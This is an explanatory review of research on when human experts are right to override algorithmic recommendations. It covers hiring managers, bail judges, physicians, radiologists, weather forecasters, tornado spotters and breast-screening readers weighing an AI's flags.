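People who hire or grant bail have private evidence, because they meet the applicant or hear the defendant. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half of new workers left within about 99 days, often after weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay. The firms began using an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.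 Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed about 25% longer.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired workers who stayed for about 6% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. With the test, workers stayed about 25% longer at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9% longer at one where the rate was a standard deviation higher.

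The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because green applicants turned the job down. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. They also compared the exceptions with applicants whom the manager had passed over at first and hired in a later month. Greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red, respectively. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. The managers also did not seem to be choosing faster workers who left sooner. Where firms measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not get higher output.

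This evidence shows that managers made too many exceptions, but not that they should have made none. It mainly compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, and even those who made many may have had good reasons for some. The managers also rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

### Bail judges

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes home before trial. In one large mid-Atlantic US city, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges often override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether those overrides make decisions more accurate.

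Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases hardly anyone will see little misconduct even if the judge's overrides are poor. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of those released miss court or are arrested. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides made the decisions worse.

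The algorithm's 80 include some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released. To estimate this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court assigning cases to judges more or less at random. More lenient judges release more of the defendants in a given range of scores. The researchers used the change in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant in that range were released. This involves some extrapolation, but several ways of doing it gave similar results.

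On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. About a fifth did better than chance but worse than the algorithm.

The successful 10% used the information in the algorithm in much the same way as the other judges, but differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing about a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

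The successful judges would have been hard to pick out in advance. They were similar to the others in demographics, politics and experience, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the model would have to track how their decisions turned out.

Judges may also have reasons other than accuracy for following or overriding a recommendation. In a 2025 paper, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases where judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases where they didn't. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. The effect across all cases may be much smaller. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes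 that AI tools have had modest effects or none on bail and sentencing decisions.

### Good overrides within a poor average

People who are usually wrong when they overrule a model can still make some overrides worth keeping. Suppose a ward's nurses overrule its model 100 times. In 20 cases they have seen something specific that isn't in the model's data, and they are right in 18. In the other 80 they have only a hunch, and they are right in 24. Overall they are right 42% of the time. Banning overrides would prevent 58 mistakes but also lose 42 correct decisions, including the 18 that were easiest to justify. Requiring a specific reason would keep those 18 and let through two mistakes.

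This works only if the ward can tell the two groups apart before the outcome, and a nurse with a hunch can usually find a reason for it. The ward would have to record the reasons and check which kinds turn out to be right.

The value of overrides also varies between fields. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, which found that differences in how well the treatment worked for different patients did not justify most of doctors' departures from the guidelines. They also cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more. Hoffman and colleagues mention evidence that scientists who review grant proposals can judge their quality better than CVs and other measurements alone would allow. They warn that their own results may not apply to more skilled work,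 where a manager's private impressions could be more valuable.

### Testing whether people know something the model lacks

Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same risk estimate, and 30 of them will deteriorate. A doctor admits 50, of whom 20 deteriorate, and sends home the other 50, of whom 10 deteriorate. If we count admission as predicting deterioration and sending a patient home as predicting none, the doctor is wrong about 40 patients, while predicting that nobody will deteriorate would be wrong about only 30. But the doctor has divided a group with a 30% risk into one with a 40% risk and one with a 20% risk, which the model could not do.

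Alur and his colleagues have turned this idea into a general test:

1. Choose the set of models that the hospital could realistically use.
2. Sort past patients into groups within which none of those models can predict who will do worse.
3. In each group, check whether the doctors' decisions still predict the outcomes.
4. Use the doctors' judgment in the groups where it does, and ignore it in the others.

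Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, make the second step precise. Let X be the recorded data, Y the outcome and f(X) a model's prediction. Patients in a group S are indistinguishable if, for every model f in the chosen set,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, so this condition means that within the group no model's predictions have more than a weak linear relationship with the outcomes.

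If the doctor's judgment Ŷ varies with the outcome inside such a group, also using it to predict the outcome reduces the average squared error by at least 4Cov(Y, Ŷ)², apart from a small allowance for α. In the example, the covariance is 0.20 − 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.05, so the error should fall by at least 0.01. It falls from 0.21, when every patient is given a 30% risk, to 0.20, when the doctor's decision splits them into two groups with risks of 40% and 20%.

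A doctor whose judgment helps in this way may have evidence the models lack, or may use the shared evidence better than any model in the chosen set.

### Bleeding patients

In 2023, Alur and colleagues ran the simplest version of the swapping test on emergency physicians, in which the patients in a group have identical records. They used 3,617 patients with bleeding in the gut and the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which estimates the risk that a patient will need treatment or die. The score doesn't include whether a patient takes blood thinners, for example, which a physician could ask about.

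Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, there were 44 in which physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two did badly. Swapping the physicians' decisions would have changed the number of mistakes only in these pairs. In 42 of them, the physicians had admitted the patient who did badly, so swapping would have made things worse. If the physicians had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, they would have had an even chance of getting each pair right, and the chance of getting at least 42 right would be less than one in a billion.

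Overall, though, the physicians admitted 86% of patients and were right 55% of the time, while a rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right 60% of the time. The physicians caught 99% of the patients who did badly, and the rule caught 98%.

The 42 pairs may somewhat overstate how much the physicians knew. Urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome, and only patients in hospital could receive it, so admitting someone could make a bad outcome more likely. This problem is less serious because specialists, not the physicians who admitted the patient, usually decided on the treatment, and because patients who were sent home and readmitted within 30 days also counted as having a bad outcome.

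Exact matches are scarce even with only nine inputs. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) sorted 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups with identical records, most of them very small. It therefore formed seven larger groups that simple decision trees, with at most three questions in a row, could not usefully divide further. The physicians' decisions still helped predict outcomes within these groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions for 724 other patients reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance.

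Using the physicians' judgment selectively looked more promising. One policy left decisions to physicians only in the group where their judgment added most, and automated the other 86%. Under this policy, the share of patients admitted among those who would have been fine fell from 77% to 54%. But it caught 97.4% of the patients who did badly, below both the physicians' 99.7% and the 99% minimum in guidelines. The researchers also compared many policies on the same 724 patients, so the best-looking ones would probably do less well on new patients.

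### Chest X-rays

Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the same test to 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in 148 cases, all eight algorithms reported a collapse, so they couldn't distinguish between those patients. The radiologists could to some extent, using only the same X-rays.

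The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. We can use these figures to work out how often each radiologist was right to disagree with the algorithms.

| | Disagreed with all eight algorithms | Right to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 35 | 18 |
| Radiologist 2 | 49 | 20 |
| Radiologist 3 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 99 | 46 |

The majority vote of five other radiologists counted as the correct answer for each X-ray. This may favour the human readers if radiologists tend to make the same mistakes.

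Taken at face value, the radiologists were right in 46% of their disagreements with the model. That is much better than chance, since only 28% of the patients in this group had no collapse. But following the radiologists every time they disagreed would have corrected 46 false alarms and missed 53 collapsed lungs. If missing a collapse is worse than a false alarm, it would be better to take another look when they disagree than to rule out a collapse on their judgment alone.

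## When forecasters depart from the weather model, who turns out right?

Disagreements between people and models are easier to check in weather forecasting than in hospitals, because a forecast doesn't change the weather, whereas a nurse who calls a doctor may prevent the deterioration he feared. The outcome is also known within days, and weather services can keep both the model's forecast and the forecaster's. In the records below, forecasters generally beat single models, but the best statistical combinations of models matched the forecasters or did slightly better.

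### How a forecast is made

A conventional weather model starts from observations of the atmosphere and uses the equations of physics to calculate how it will change. An AI weather model learns how the atmosphere tends to change from decades of past weather. Both kinds make some errors repeatedly, such as predicting temperatures that are too high in a particular valley.

The next step is to correct those errors statistically. *Model output statistics* (MOS) uses past cases to relate a model's output to the weather that stations then measured. A simpler method keeps a running average of the model's errors at each place and subtracts it from the next forecast. Novak, Bailey and colleagues, in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, published in 2014, give the formula that this national office of the US National Weather Service used:

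new bias = (1 − w) × old bias + w × latest error

The weight w was 2%. Suppose a model has been 3°F too warm in a town on average, and today it is 8°F too warm. The new bias is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 8, or 3.1°F, so one unusual day barely changes it. But the correction also adapts slowly. If the model's typical error changes and the office updates the average once a day, the correction takes about 34 days to get halfway to the new value.

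In 2012, two forecasters at the center worked together on the forecast for three to seven days ahead. They chose how much weight to give each corrected model, and software combined the models. They could then edit the temperature by hand at 448 points, and the software spread their changes across the map.

Forecasters and weather models start from largely the same observations. The main exception is the first 6 to 12 hours of a rain forecast, when forecasters rely heavily on observations that arrived after the model began its run.

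### Small and large changes

Novak and colleagues scored rain forecasts by dividing the area where heavy rain was correctly forecast by the total area where it was forecast or fell. For an inch of rain in the first 24 hours, forecasters scored 20% to 40% higher than the two main American models, the NAM and the GFS, and 5% to 15% higher than the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Some of that advantage may have come from timing, because the forecasters issued their overnight forecast five hours after the GFS came out and three hours after the European model did.

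Novak and colleagues sorted forecasters' changes to daily maximum temperature forecasts by size. The forecasts were for four to seven days ahead in 2012, and the baseline was the GFS weather model after statistical correction (MOS). Small changes were common and reduced the error by about 5%. Changes of more than 8°F were rare, but they were usually in the right direction and reduced the error by nearly 15%.

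Forecasters can reduce the average error by 15% even if many of their changes make the forecast worse. Suppose they lower 100 temperature forecasts by 8°F each. In 56 cases the guidance was 10°F too warm, so the error falls to 2°F. In the other 44 it was 2°F too cool, so the error rises to 10°F. The average error still falls from about 6.5°F to 5.5°F, a 15% improvement. The real mix of good and bad changes may have been quite different, but it can't be worked out from the average alone.

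A forecaster who departed far from the GFS may also have been agreeing with another model. The forecasters could see the European model and several *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts run from slightly different starting conditions or with different models. A forecaster who changed the temperature by 10°F may have noticed something that all the models missed, or may have preferred the European forecast that day. Choosing between models takes skill too, but a statistical blend can do much of that job.

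Blends of model runs already matched or beat the forecasters on some forecasts. After bias correction, the average of the European ensemble was more accurate than the forecasters for maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead. A corrected rain ensemble, available an hour before the forecasters' first-day forecast, did about as well as they did, even for three inches of rain in a day, where experience might be expected to matter most. Novak and colleagues concluded that it was premature to claim that forecasters were superior.

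Novak and colleagues did not break down the comparison with these stronger ensembles by the size of the forecasters' changes. The largest changes might have improved on the ensembles even though the forecasts as a whole did not. Statistical correction works best on errors that recur, so unusual weather leaves more for a person to fix. For example, Novak and colleagues mention forecasters removing a model from the blend because it had produced a spurious tropical cyclone.

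The forecasters also seem to have become better at choosing when to intervene. Their advantage over the European model's rain forecasts nearly doubled in five years. Novak and colleagues attribute this partly to starting from the best available guidance and changing it only when confidence was high. Dawes, Faust and Meehl thought similar restraint might let clinicians improve on a formula. But the meteorologist Lance Bosart argued that as automation increases, forecasters may lose their skill at recognising when to depart from the guidance.

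### Days of sharp change

*Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Versus Model Output Statistics* (Baars, Mass and Albright) compares forecasters with a simple average of four MOS forecasts. It covers temperature and rain forecasts up to two days ahead at 30 US stations, from July to early November 2003. It also looks separately at days when the temperature differed by 10°F from the day before.

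| | Forecasters | Average of four MOS forecasts | Best single MOS forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature error, all days | 2.35°F | 2.29°F | 2.56°F |
| Temperature error, days of sharp change | 3.64°F | 3.48°F | 3.63°F |
| Rain score (lower is better) | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.093 |

Over all days, the forecasters and the average differ by only 0.06°F, and Baars and colleagues report no test of whether chance could explain the difference. The forecasters were slightly better at the first day's maximum temperature (2.04°F against 2.10°F) and worse at the following night's minimum (2.26°F against 2.10°F). The four months were also mostly warm, so the forecasters had few winter storms to predict.

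The results for sharp changes and the finding by Novak and colleagues that forecasters were most useful when they made large changes can both be true, because the first concerns changes in the weather and the second concerns changes to the forecast. If all four models correctly predict a cold front two days ahead, the temperature may drop 20°F and the forecaster has nothing to correct. Baars and colleagues would count that day as one of sharp change, but it would not appear among the large edits of Novak and colleagues. On another day, a model may wrongly predict a front, so the forecaster raises the predicted temperature by 10°F and the weather stays much as it was the day before. That day would count as a large edit but not as a sharp change.

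The benchmarks also differ. Novak and colleagues compared the edits with a single corrected model. An average of four forecasts is harder to beat because averaging cancels some of their separate errors. Over all days in 2003, forecasters also beat each individual MOS forecast, the best one by about 8%.

That advantage disappeared on days of sharp change, when the forecasters only matched the best single forecast. So the stronger benchmark doesn't fully explain this. Dramatic weather alone is apparently a poor reason to overrule the guidance, and a forecaster also needs some reason to think the guidance is wrong about it.

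### What a spotter sees and radar misses

Tornado warnings are different because people outdoors have evidence that radar often misses. Radar can show that a storm is rotating, but its beam rises with distance and often passes well above the base of the cloud. Someone a few miles from the storm may be able to see whether the rotation reaches the ground.

The National Weather Service trains volunteer spotters to report what they see of severe storms. Doswell, Moller and Brooks, in *Storm Spotting and Public Awareness since the First Tornado Forecasts of 1948*, describe how the system worked in the late 1990s. A national center issued a "watch" for an area of roughly 25,000 square kilometres where severe storms were likely, and local emergency managers sent out their spotters. The spotters reported to a local operations center, which passed the reports to forecasters. A forecaster could issue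 a warning because of a report, or issue one based on radar and use later reports to decide what to do next.

The forecaster in this setting weighs a spotter's report against a radar image and the risk implied by the day's temperature and humidity. The problem is similar, except that there may be no computed probability to overrule.

*The Pecos County, Texas Hail Storms of 10 May 2002* (Lindley and Morgan, 2004) describes an evening when radar repeatedly suggested tornadoes and forecasters faced four difficult decisions. Three rotating storms crossed the county in about six hours and dropped hail as large as softballs. At first, the forecasters expected large hail but no tornadoes, because the cloud bases were about 1,650 metres up, which is typical of storms that don't produce tornadoes. A model predicted that the bases would get lower by evening, so the forecasters expected the tornado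 risk to rise.

| Local time | Radar | What people saw | Tornado warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 p.m. | Strong rotation | A funnel cloud, small and high | No |
| 7:15 p.m. | A hook-shaped echo, with broad rotation | A high, disorganised cloud base | No |
| 7:50–8:20 p.m. | Signs of a possible tornado, with broad rotation | A slowly rotating, lowered cloud that spread out as it neared the city of Fort Stockton | No |
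| 8:41–8:45 p.m. | Rotation that quickly strengthened and tightened | A funnel cloud | Yes |

At 8:49 p.m., four minutes after the warning, the spotter saw dust whirling beneath the funnel. The tornado was in the weakest category and lasted ten seconds. No one observed another tornado that evening, so the three decisions not to warn were also right.

The clearest conflict came at 7:15. Lindley and Morgan write that forecasters with only the radar would have been inclined to issue a warning, and fully justified in doing so. The first case was less simple because a store manager's report of a funnel cloud seemed to agree with the radar. The forecasters stayed in contact with him and learned that the funnel was small and far above the ground. Had they recorded only "funnel cloud", his report would have been a reason to warn.

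This case covers a single evening, and Lindley and Morgan present it as an example of good decisions. Morgan was the main spotter. Both the spotter reports and the height of the clouds gave the forecasters reason to doubt the radar. Lindley and Morgan say the forecasters gave the reports more weight because most matched what the cloud height had led them to expect. The case therefore doesn't show what to do when a spotter contradicts both the radar and the forecasters' expectations.

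### Missed tornadoes and false reports

A spotter's report of no tornado is reassuring only if he would probably have seen one had it been there. Suppose radar indicates a 30% chance that a tornado is on the ground. If a spotter with a clear view would miss 5% of tornadoes, his report that there is none lowers the estimated chance to about 2%. If rain and darkness would hide 60% of them, the same report lowers it only to about 20%.

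Doswell and colleagues explain that spotters have particular trouble in the eastern third of the United States, where low clouds, haze, trees, hills and buildings block the view. A spotter in open country in West Texas has a much clearer view, but can still report only what is happening at the time. The storm that passed over Fort Stockton without a tornado produced one about half an hour later.

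Spotters can also report tornadoes that don't exist. In 1959 the Weather Bureau, as the service was then called, gave its observers a handbook with photographs of things that can be mistaken for tornadoes. A 1995 training video teaches spotters to tell which lowered clouds are likely to produce tornadoes. Doswell and colleagues add that local emergency managers sometimes panic and sound sirens without good reason. They don't say how often any of these mistakes happen, so their account isn't enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for a spotter's report.

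Error rates are hard to measure because spotters also help to establish what happened. Doswell and colleagues show that the recorded number of tornadoes rose as spotter programmes spread, and they attribute this partly to better detection. A warning based on radar can therefore look like a false alarm when nobody saw the tornado. In Pecos County, Lindley and Morgan could partly rule this out because surveys after the storms found no tornado damage.

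### Do forecasters still edit the forecast?

The models that forecasters use have changed a great deal since 2012. NOAA, the agency that includes the National Weather Service, put AI weather models into operation in December 2025. According to CBS News, one of them, the AIGFS, produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that the GFS needs. WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models* reports that the first version was better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones but worse at predicting their strength. A forecaster could therefore have good reason to accept the model's path for a hurricane but reject its wind speeds. *NOAA shuts down longtime and at times controversial model* (Wulfeck, 2026) reports that NOAA has also retired the NAM, one of the models that forecasters used to beat easily.

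Most routine US forecasts now start from the National Blend of Models, which corrects the forecasts of many models for their recent errors and combines them. For temperature and similar quantities, it gives more weight to the models that have recently been most accurate. Version 5.0 began running on 5 May 2026, and NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) lists two AI systems among the new inputs.

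According to Manikin and Rudack's *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)*, official slides from April 2026, the blend is now the National Weather Service's gridded forecast for four to seven days ahead across the contiguous United States. The Weather Prediction Center makes "only minor edits" to it, in consultation with local offices. For the first three days, local offices start from the blend and make their own changes, though the service plans to move those days to a national process too. The service's *NBM Webinar Notes* (2026) describe the manual adjustments as relatively limited, and give the long-term aim as letting forecasters spend more time on dangerous weather and on advising people who have to act on it.

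Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center still use some judgment about the models. On 8 April, they described starting from a broad mix of individual models and giving more weight to ensemble averages for later days, while staying close to the National Blend (Weather Prediction Center, 2026). The center has traditionally drawn maps of fronts and pressure as well as temperature grids, so some of that work may have gone into the maps rather than the grids.

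Local offices are also making fewer routine changes. Main (2026) explains in *Changes to NWS Operations for 2026* that the office in Albany, New York, used to update its forecast every four hours for the next 12 hours or so. It now updates that forecast only if it is significantly off track.

This policy keeps the large departures, which helped most in 2012, and gives up many of the small ones. It is probably sensible, since the small changes gained only about 5% over a starting point much weaker than today's blend. But the 15% gain from large changes was over the same starting point, so it doesn't show how much forecasters would add now.

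### When the blend is likely to be wrong

One of the blend's known weaknesses, which give forecasters specific reasons to depart from it, comes from averaging. If four models predict an inch of snow and a fifth predicts 11 inches, their simple average is 3 inches, which none of them predicted. The National Weather Service acknowledges that the blend, by design, mutes signals of major events that appear in individual models. A forecaster who warns of a major snowstorm may therefore be overruling the blend but agreeing with one of the models in it.

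The correction can also fail when the seasons change. Suppose a model has run 4°F too cool since late winter, and then correctly predicts 95°F on the first hot day of the year. The correction adds 4°F and raises the forecast to 99°F. Manikin and Rudack show a similar case, in which the correction raised forecast temperatures that were already high. A forecaster who knows how the correction works can see the problem without private evidence about the weather.

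The National Weather Service (2026) announced a fix, effective 28 July, for anomalous temperatures in the blend, notably on coasts and around the Great Lakes. Among other changes, the service gave less weight to older days when calculating the correction. A forecaster who keeps adjusting for an error like this after the service has fixed it will make the forecast worse.

Sometimes the blend's figures contradict each other. Earlier versions could predict 9.84 inches of rain while giving a 4% chance of more than 5 inches, because they calculated the two figures separately. Version 5.0 derives most such figures from the same set of possible outcomes, so forecasters should see fewer contradictions, but they will also have fewer of these clues that something has gone wrong.

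### Forecasters' trust in AI models

Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 50 working forecasters in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo for *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*. The forecasters said they learned how good the models were mainly by comparing forecasts with what happened on their own shifts, but also by talking to colleagues and reading statistical reports.

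The forecasters wrote comments about particular forecasts on sticky notes. In 81% of the notes, they expressed confidence in their own assessment, and in about 60% they criticized the models. They mostly expressed high confidence when they criticized the models, and generally less when their comments were favourable.

The forecasters' complaints could be a sign of algorithm aversion, since Dietvorst and colleagues found that people quickly lose confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. But the forecasters chose what to write about, and may have found problems more worth mentioning. Several of their complaints also matched weaknesses that earlier studies had documented. Remes and colleagues collected opinions and did not test whether the forecasters were right about the models or whether their edits improved the forecasts.

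Forecasters at the Bergen and Oslo workshops also described what it would take for them to trust AI forecasts as much as conventional ones. They wanted the AI models to match observations at least as closely as conventional models do, in both ordinary and extreme weather. They wanted to know what data the AI models were trained on and whether the forecasts made physical sense. They also wanted to use the AI models alongside the existing ones for at least 6 to 12 months.

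A one-year trial would show forecasters how a model handles most ordinary weather, but not rare events. A storm that hits a particular town once every ten years has about a 10% chance of arriving during the trial. The forecasters also asked for case studies of past extremes, which would help as long as the model had not been trained on those events.

They also wanted better records of their own decisions. Norway issues yellow, orange and red warnings, with red the most severe, and the forecasters noted that the institute mostly checks the orange and red ones. They asked it to check the yellow warnings too, and suggested tools that would automatically send them the results of their forecasts.

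## When a radiologist and an AI read the same image differently, who is right?

A forecaster finds out within days whether the model was right, but in breast screening it can take three years, because a woman the readers send home may have a cancer that causes no symptoms until later. The readers and the AI also work mostly from the same X-ray images. In a large British study with more than three years of follow-up, readers who rejected an AI's warning were usually right, but mainly because most of the women it flagged were healthy. They also rejected most of its warnings about cancers that screening had missed.

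The UK's National Health Service invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two people read each mammogram and decide whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. If they disagree, the case goes to *arbitration*, where another reader or a panel decides. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

### How many warnings survive arbitration?

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested replacing the second reader with an AI. They started with old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres and analysed 45,602 of them. The first opinion always came from the original first reader. The second came from either the original second reader or an AI made by Google. When a case needed arbitration, two readers from a group of 22 looked at it together and decided. They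 arbitrated 8,732 times, and could see the earlier opinions and any areas the AI had marked.

Because the mammograms were old, Warren and colleagues knew that 723 of the women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The original screening found 352 of these cancers, and the next round found 235. The other 136 were *interval cancers*, which caused symptoms before the next round.

The table shows how many women at least one of the two readers flagged, and how many were still due for recall after arbitration. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

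| | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer | 3,900 | 1,570 | 5,300 | 1,440 |
| Cancer found at the original screening | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancer | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

When the AI was the second reader, arbitration spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but also dismissed 117 cancers. Specificity rose from 88.2% to 96.8%, while sensitivity for interval cancers fell from 32.4% to 8.8%, and most of the AI's advantage in early detection disappeared. After arbitration, a human reader paired with the AI caught 356 cancers and two human readers caught 347, a difference that could be due to chance.

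Recalling everyone who was not recalled after arbitration would have meant about 33 unnecessary recalls for each cancer. That is worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 33 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. The true number of unnecessary recalls per cancer found is probably higher, because further tests would not have found all 117 cancers so early.

The arbitrating readers rejected the AI's flags for 2,400 women, of whom 2,307 (96%) had no cancer. But about 88% of all the women the AI flagged had no cancer, so rejecting flags at random would have been right about 88% of the time. The women whose flags the readers rejected were also more than twice as likely to have cancer as the average woman in the study (3.9% against 1.6%).

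How well the readers could tell correct flags from false alarms depended on whether the original screening had found the cancer. With the AI as second reader, arbitration rejected the flags of only 7% of the flagged women whose cancer the original screening had found, partly because human readers had already seen those cancers once. It rejected the flags of 75% of the flagged women whose cancer was found later and 73% of those who were healthy. With two human readers, the last two figures were 59% and 60%. The readers therefore did about as well as chance at telling the cancers that screening had missed from false alarms.

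The AI also created more work for arbitrators. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, the number of arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which arbitrated every recall, it rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Since the AI had replaced half of the initial readings, total reading time still fell by about 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same AI on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services. They estimated that it would increase arbitration readings by 60% but cut total reading time by 32%. The AI flagged 6.5% of the women in that test. When they ran it live at two services, without letting it affect anyone's care, it flagged 11% to 12% until they reset its threshold. After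 a change like that, readers may have to relearn how often the AI is right.

### A correct flag in the wrong place

The readers rejected flags on 93 women who did have cancer. In 80 of these women, the cancer was found only between screenings or at the next one. Warren and colleagues had the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 and compared it with the AI's marks. In 36 women, the AI had not marked the cancer correctly. In 24 it had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked the cancer and other places. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one but not another.

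Suppose an AI marks a harmless patch of calcium in a woman's left breast, and two years later she develops symptoms from a cancer in her right breast. If we score results by woman, not by location in the breast, the AI was right and the readers who rejected its flag were wrong. But the readers were right that the spot it marked was not cancer. Recalling her would have helped only if the further tests had covered her right breast and the cancer had already been large enough to find.

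Some flags of this kind are luck. The AI flagged 7% of healthy women, so flags unrelated to cancer would still have fallen on about 26 of the 371 women whose cancers came to light later. It flagged about 105 of them, far more than luck would produce, but marked the right place in only about half of those it flagged. Kelly and colleagues found much the same. The AI in their study flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer, and 88% of those flags were in the correct breast and 58% were on the cancer itself.

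Other cancers are not visible on the screening images, even to radiologists who know that cancer was diagnosed later. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reviews 46 interval cancers in women screened with tomosynthesis, a kind of mammography that images the breast in layers. Radiologists who re-examined the images classed 19 of the cancers as true negatives, meaning that the original readers had missed nothing. The AI marked the right place for 16 cancers and the wrong place for 11.

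Therefore, in at most 48 of the 84 women, the AI marked a cancer that the London readers dismissed. False marks may have made the readers more likely to dismiss correct ones. Women with cancer whose flags the readers rejected had an average of 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

### What earlier images add

If a woman had attended before, the London readers could also compare her new mammogram with the previous one, while the AI analysed only the new one. A harmless lump often looks the same three years later, but most cancers grow. Suppose 90% of harmless lumps look unchanged, compared with 30% of cancers. Seeing no change then has a likelihood ratio of one-third and lowers a 3% risk of cancer to about 1%.

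*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in live screening in Aberdeen. Readers assessed each mammogram in the usual way, without seeing the AI's result. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers looked again. The senior readers reviewed 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had found.

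The senior readers turned down the other 1,290 flags. In 54% of these cases, they did so because the breast had not changed notably since the last mammogram, and in another 30%, because the area the AI had marked looked benign. They spent no more than 30 seconds on most of the reviews, about half the time of an ordinary reading.

The routine decision not to recall was wrong for at least 11 of the 1,345 women, or 0.8%. The number may grow, because de Vries and colleagues do not yet have three years of follow-up. For four of the 11, a human reader had also wanted a recall, but an arbitrator had decided against it.

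Kelly and colleagues also found evidence that earlier images matter. Among women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images, the AI flagged 7.1% and the first human reader 11.8%, yet the AI found at least as many cancers. Among women who had attended before, the AI found the most cancers but also flagged the most women. People seem to raise far fewer false alarms when they have earlier images to compare with.

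Earlier images can mislead readers as well. In the London study, readers rejected the AI's flags for some women who had cancer. Of these women, 75% had earlier images, compared with about 50% of all the women who went to arbitration with an AI opinion. Some cancers grow slowly, so a reader who sees no change since the earlier image may mistake a cancer for a harmless lump.

### Did the panels distrust the AI?

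In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, two radiologists and an AI read every mammogram separately. A panel then discussed each woman whom any of the three had flagged. The table shows the results from *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, a 2025 analysis by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues.

| Who flagged the woman | Women discussed | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
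|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Two radiologists | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. But among the women they recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. These figures alone don't show that the panels trusted the AI too little and sent home many women with cancer.

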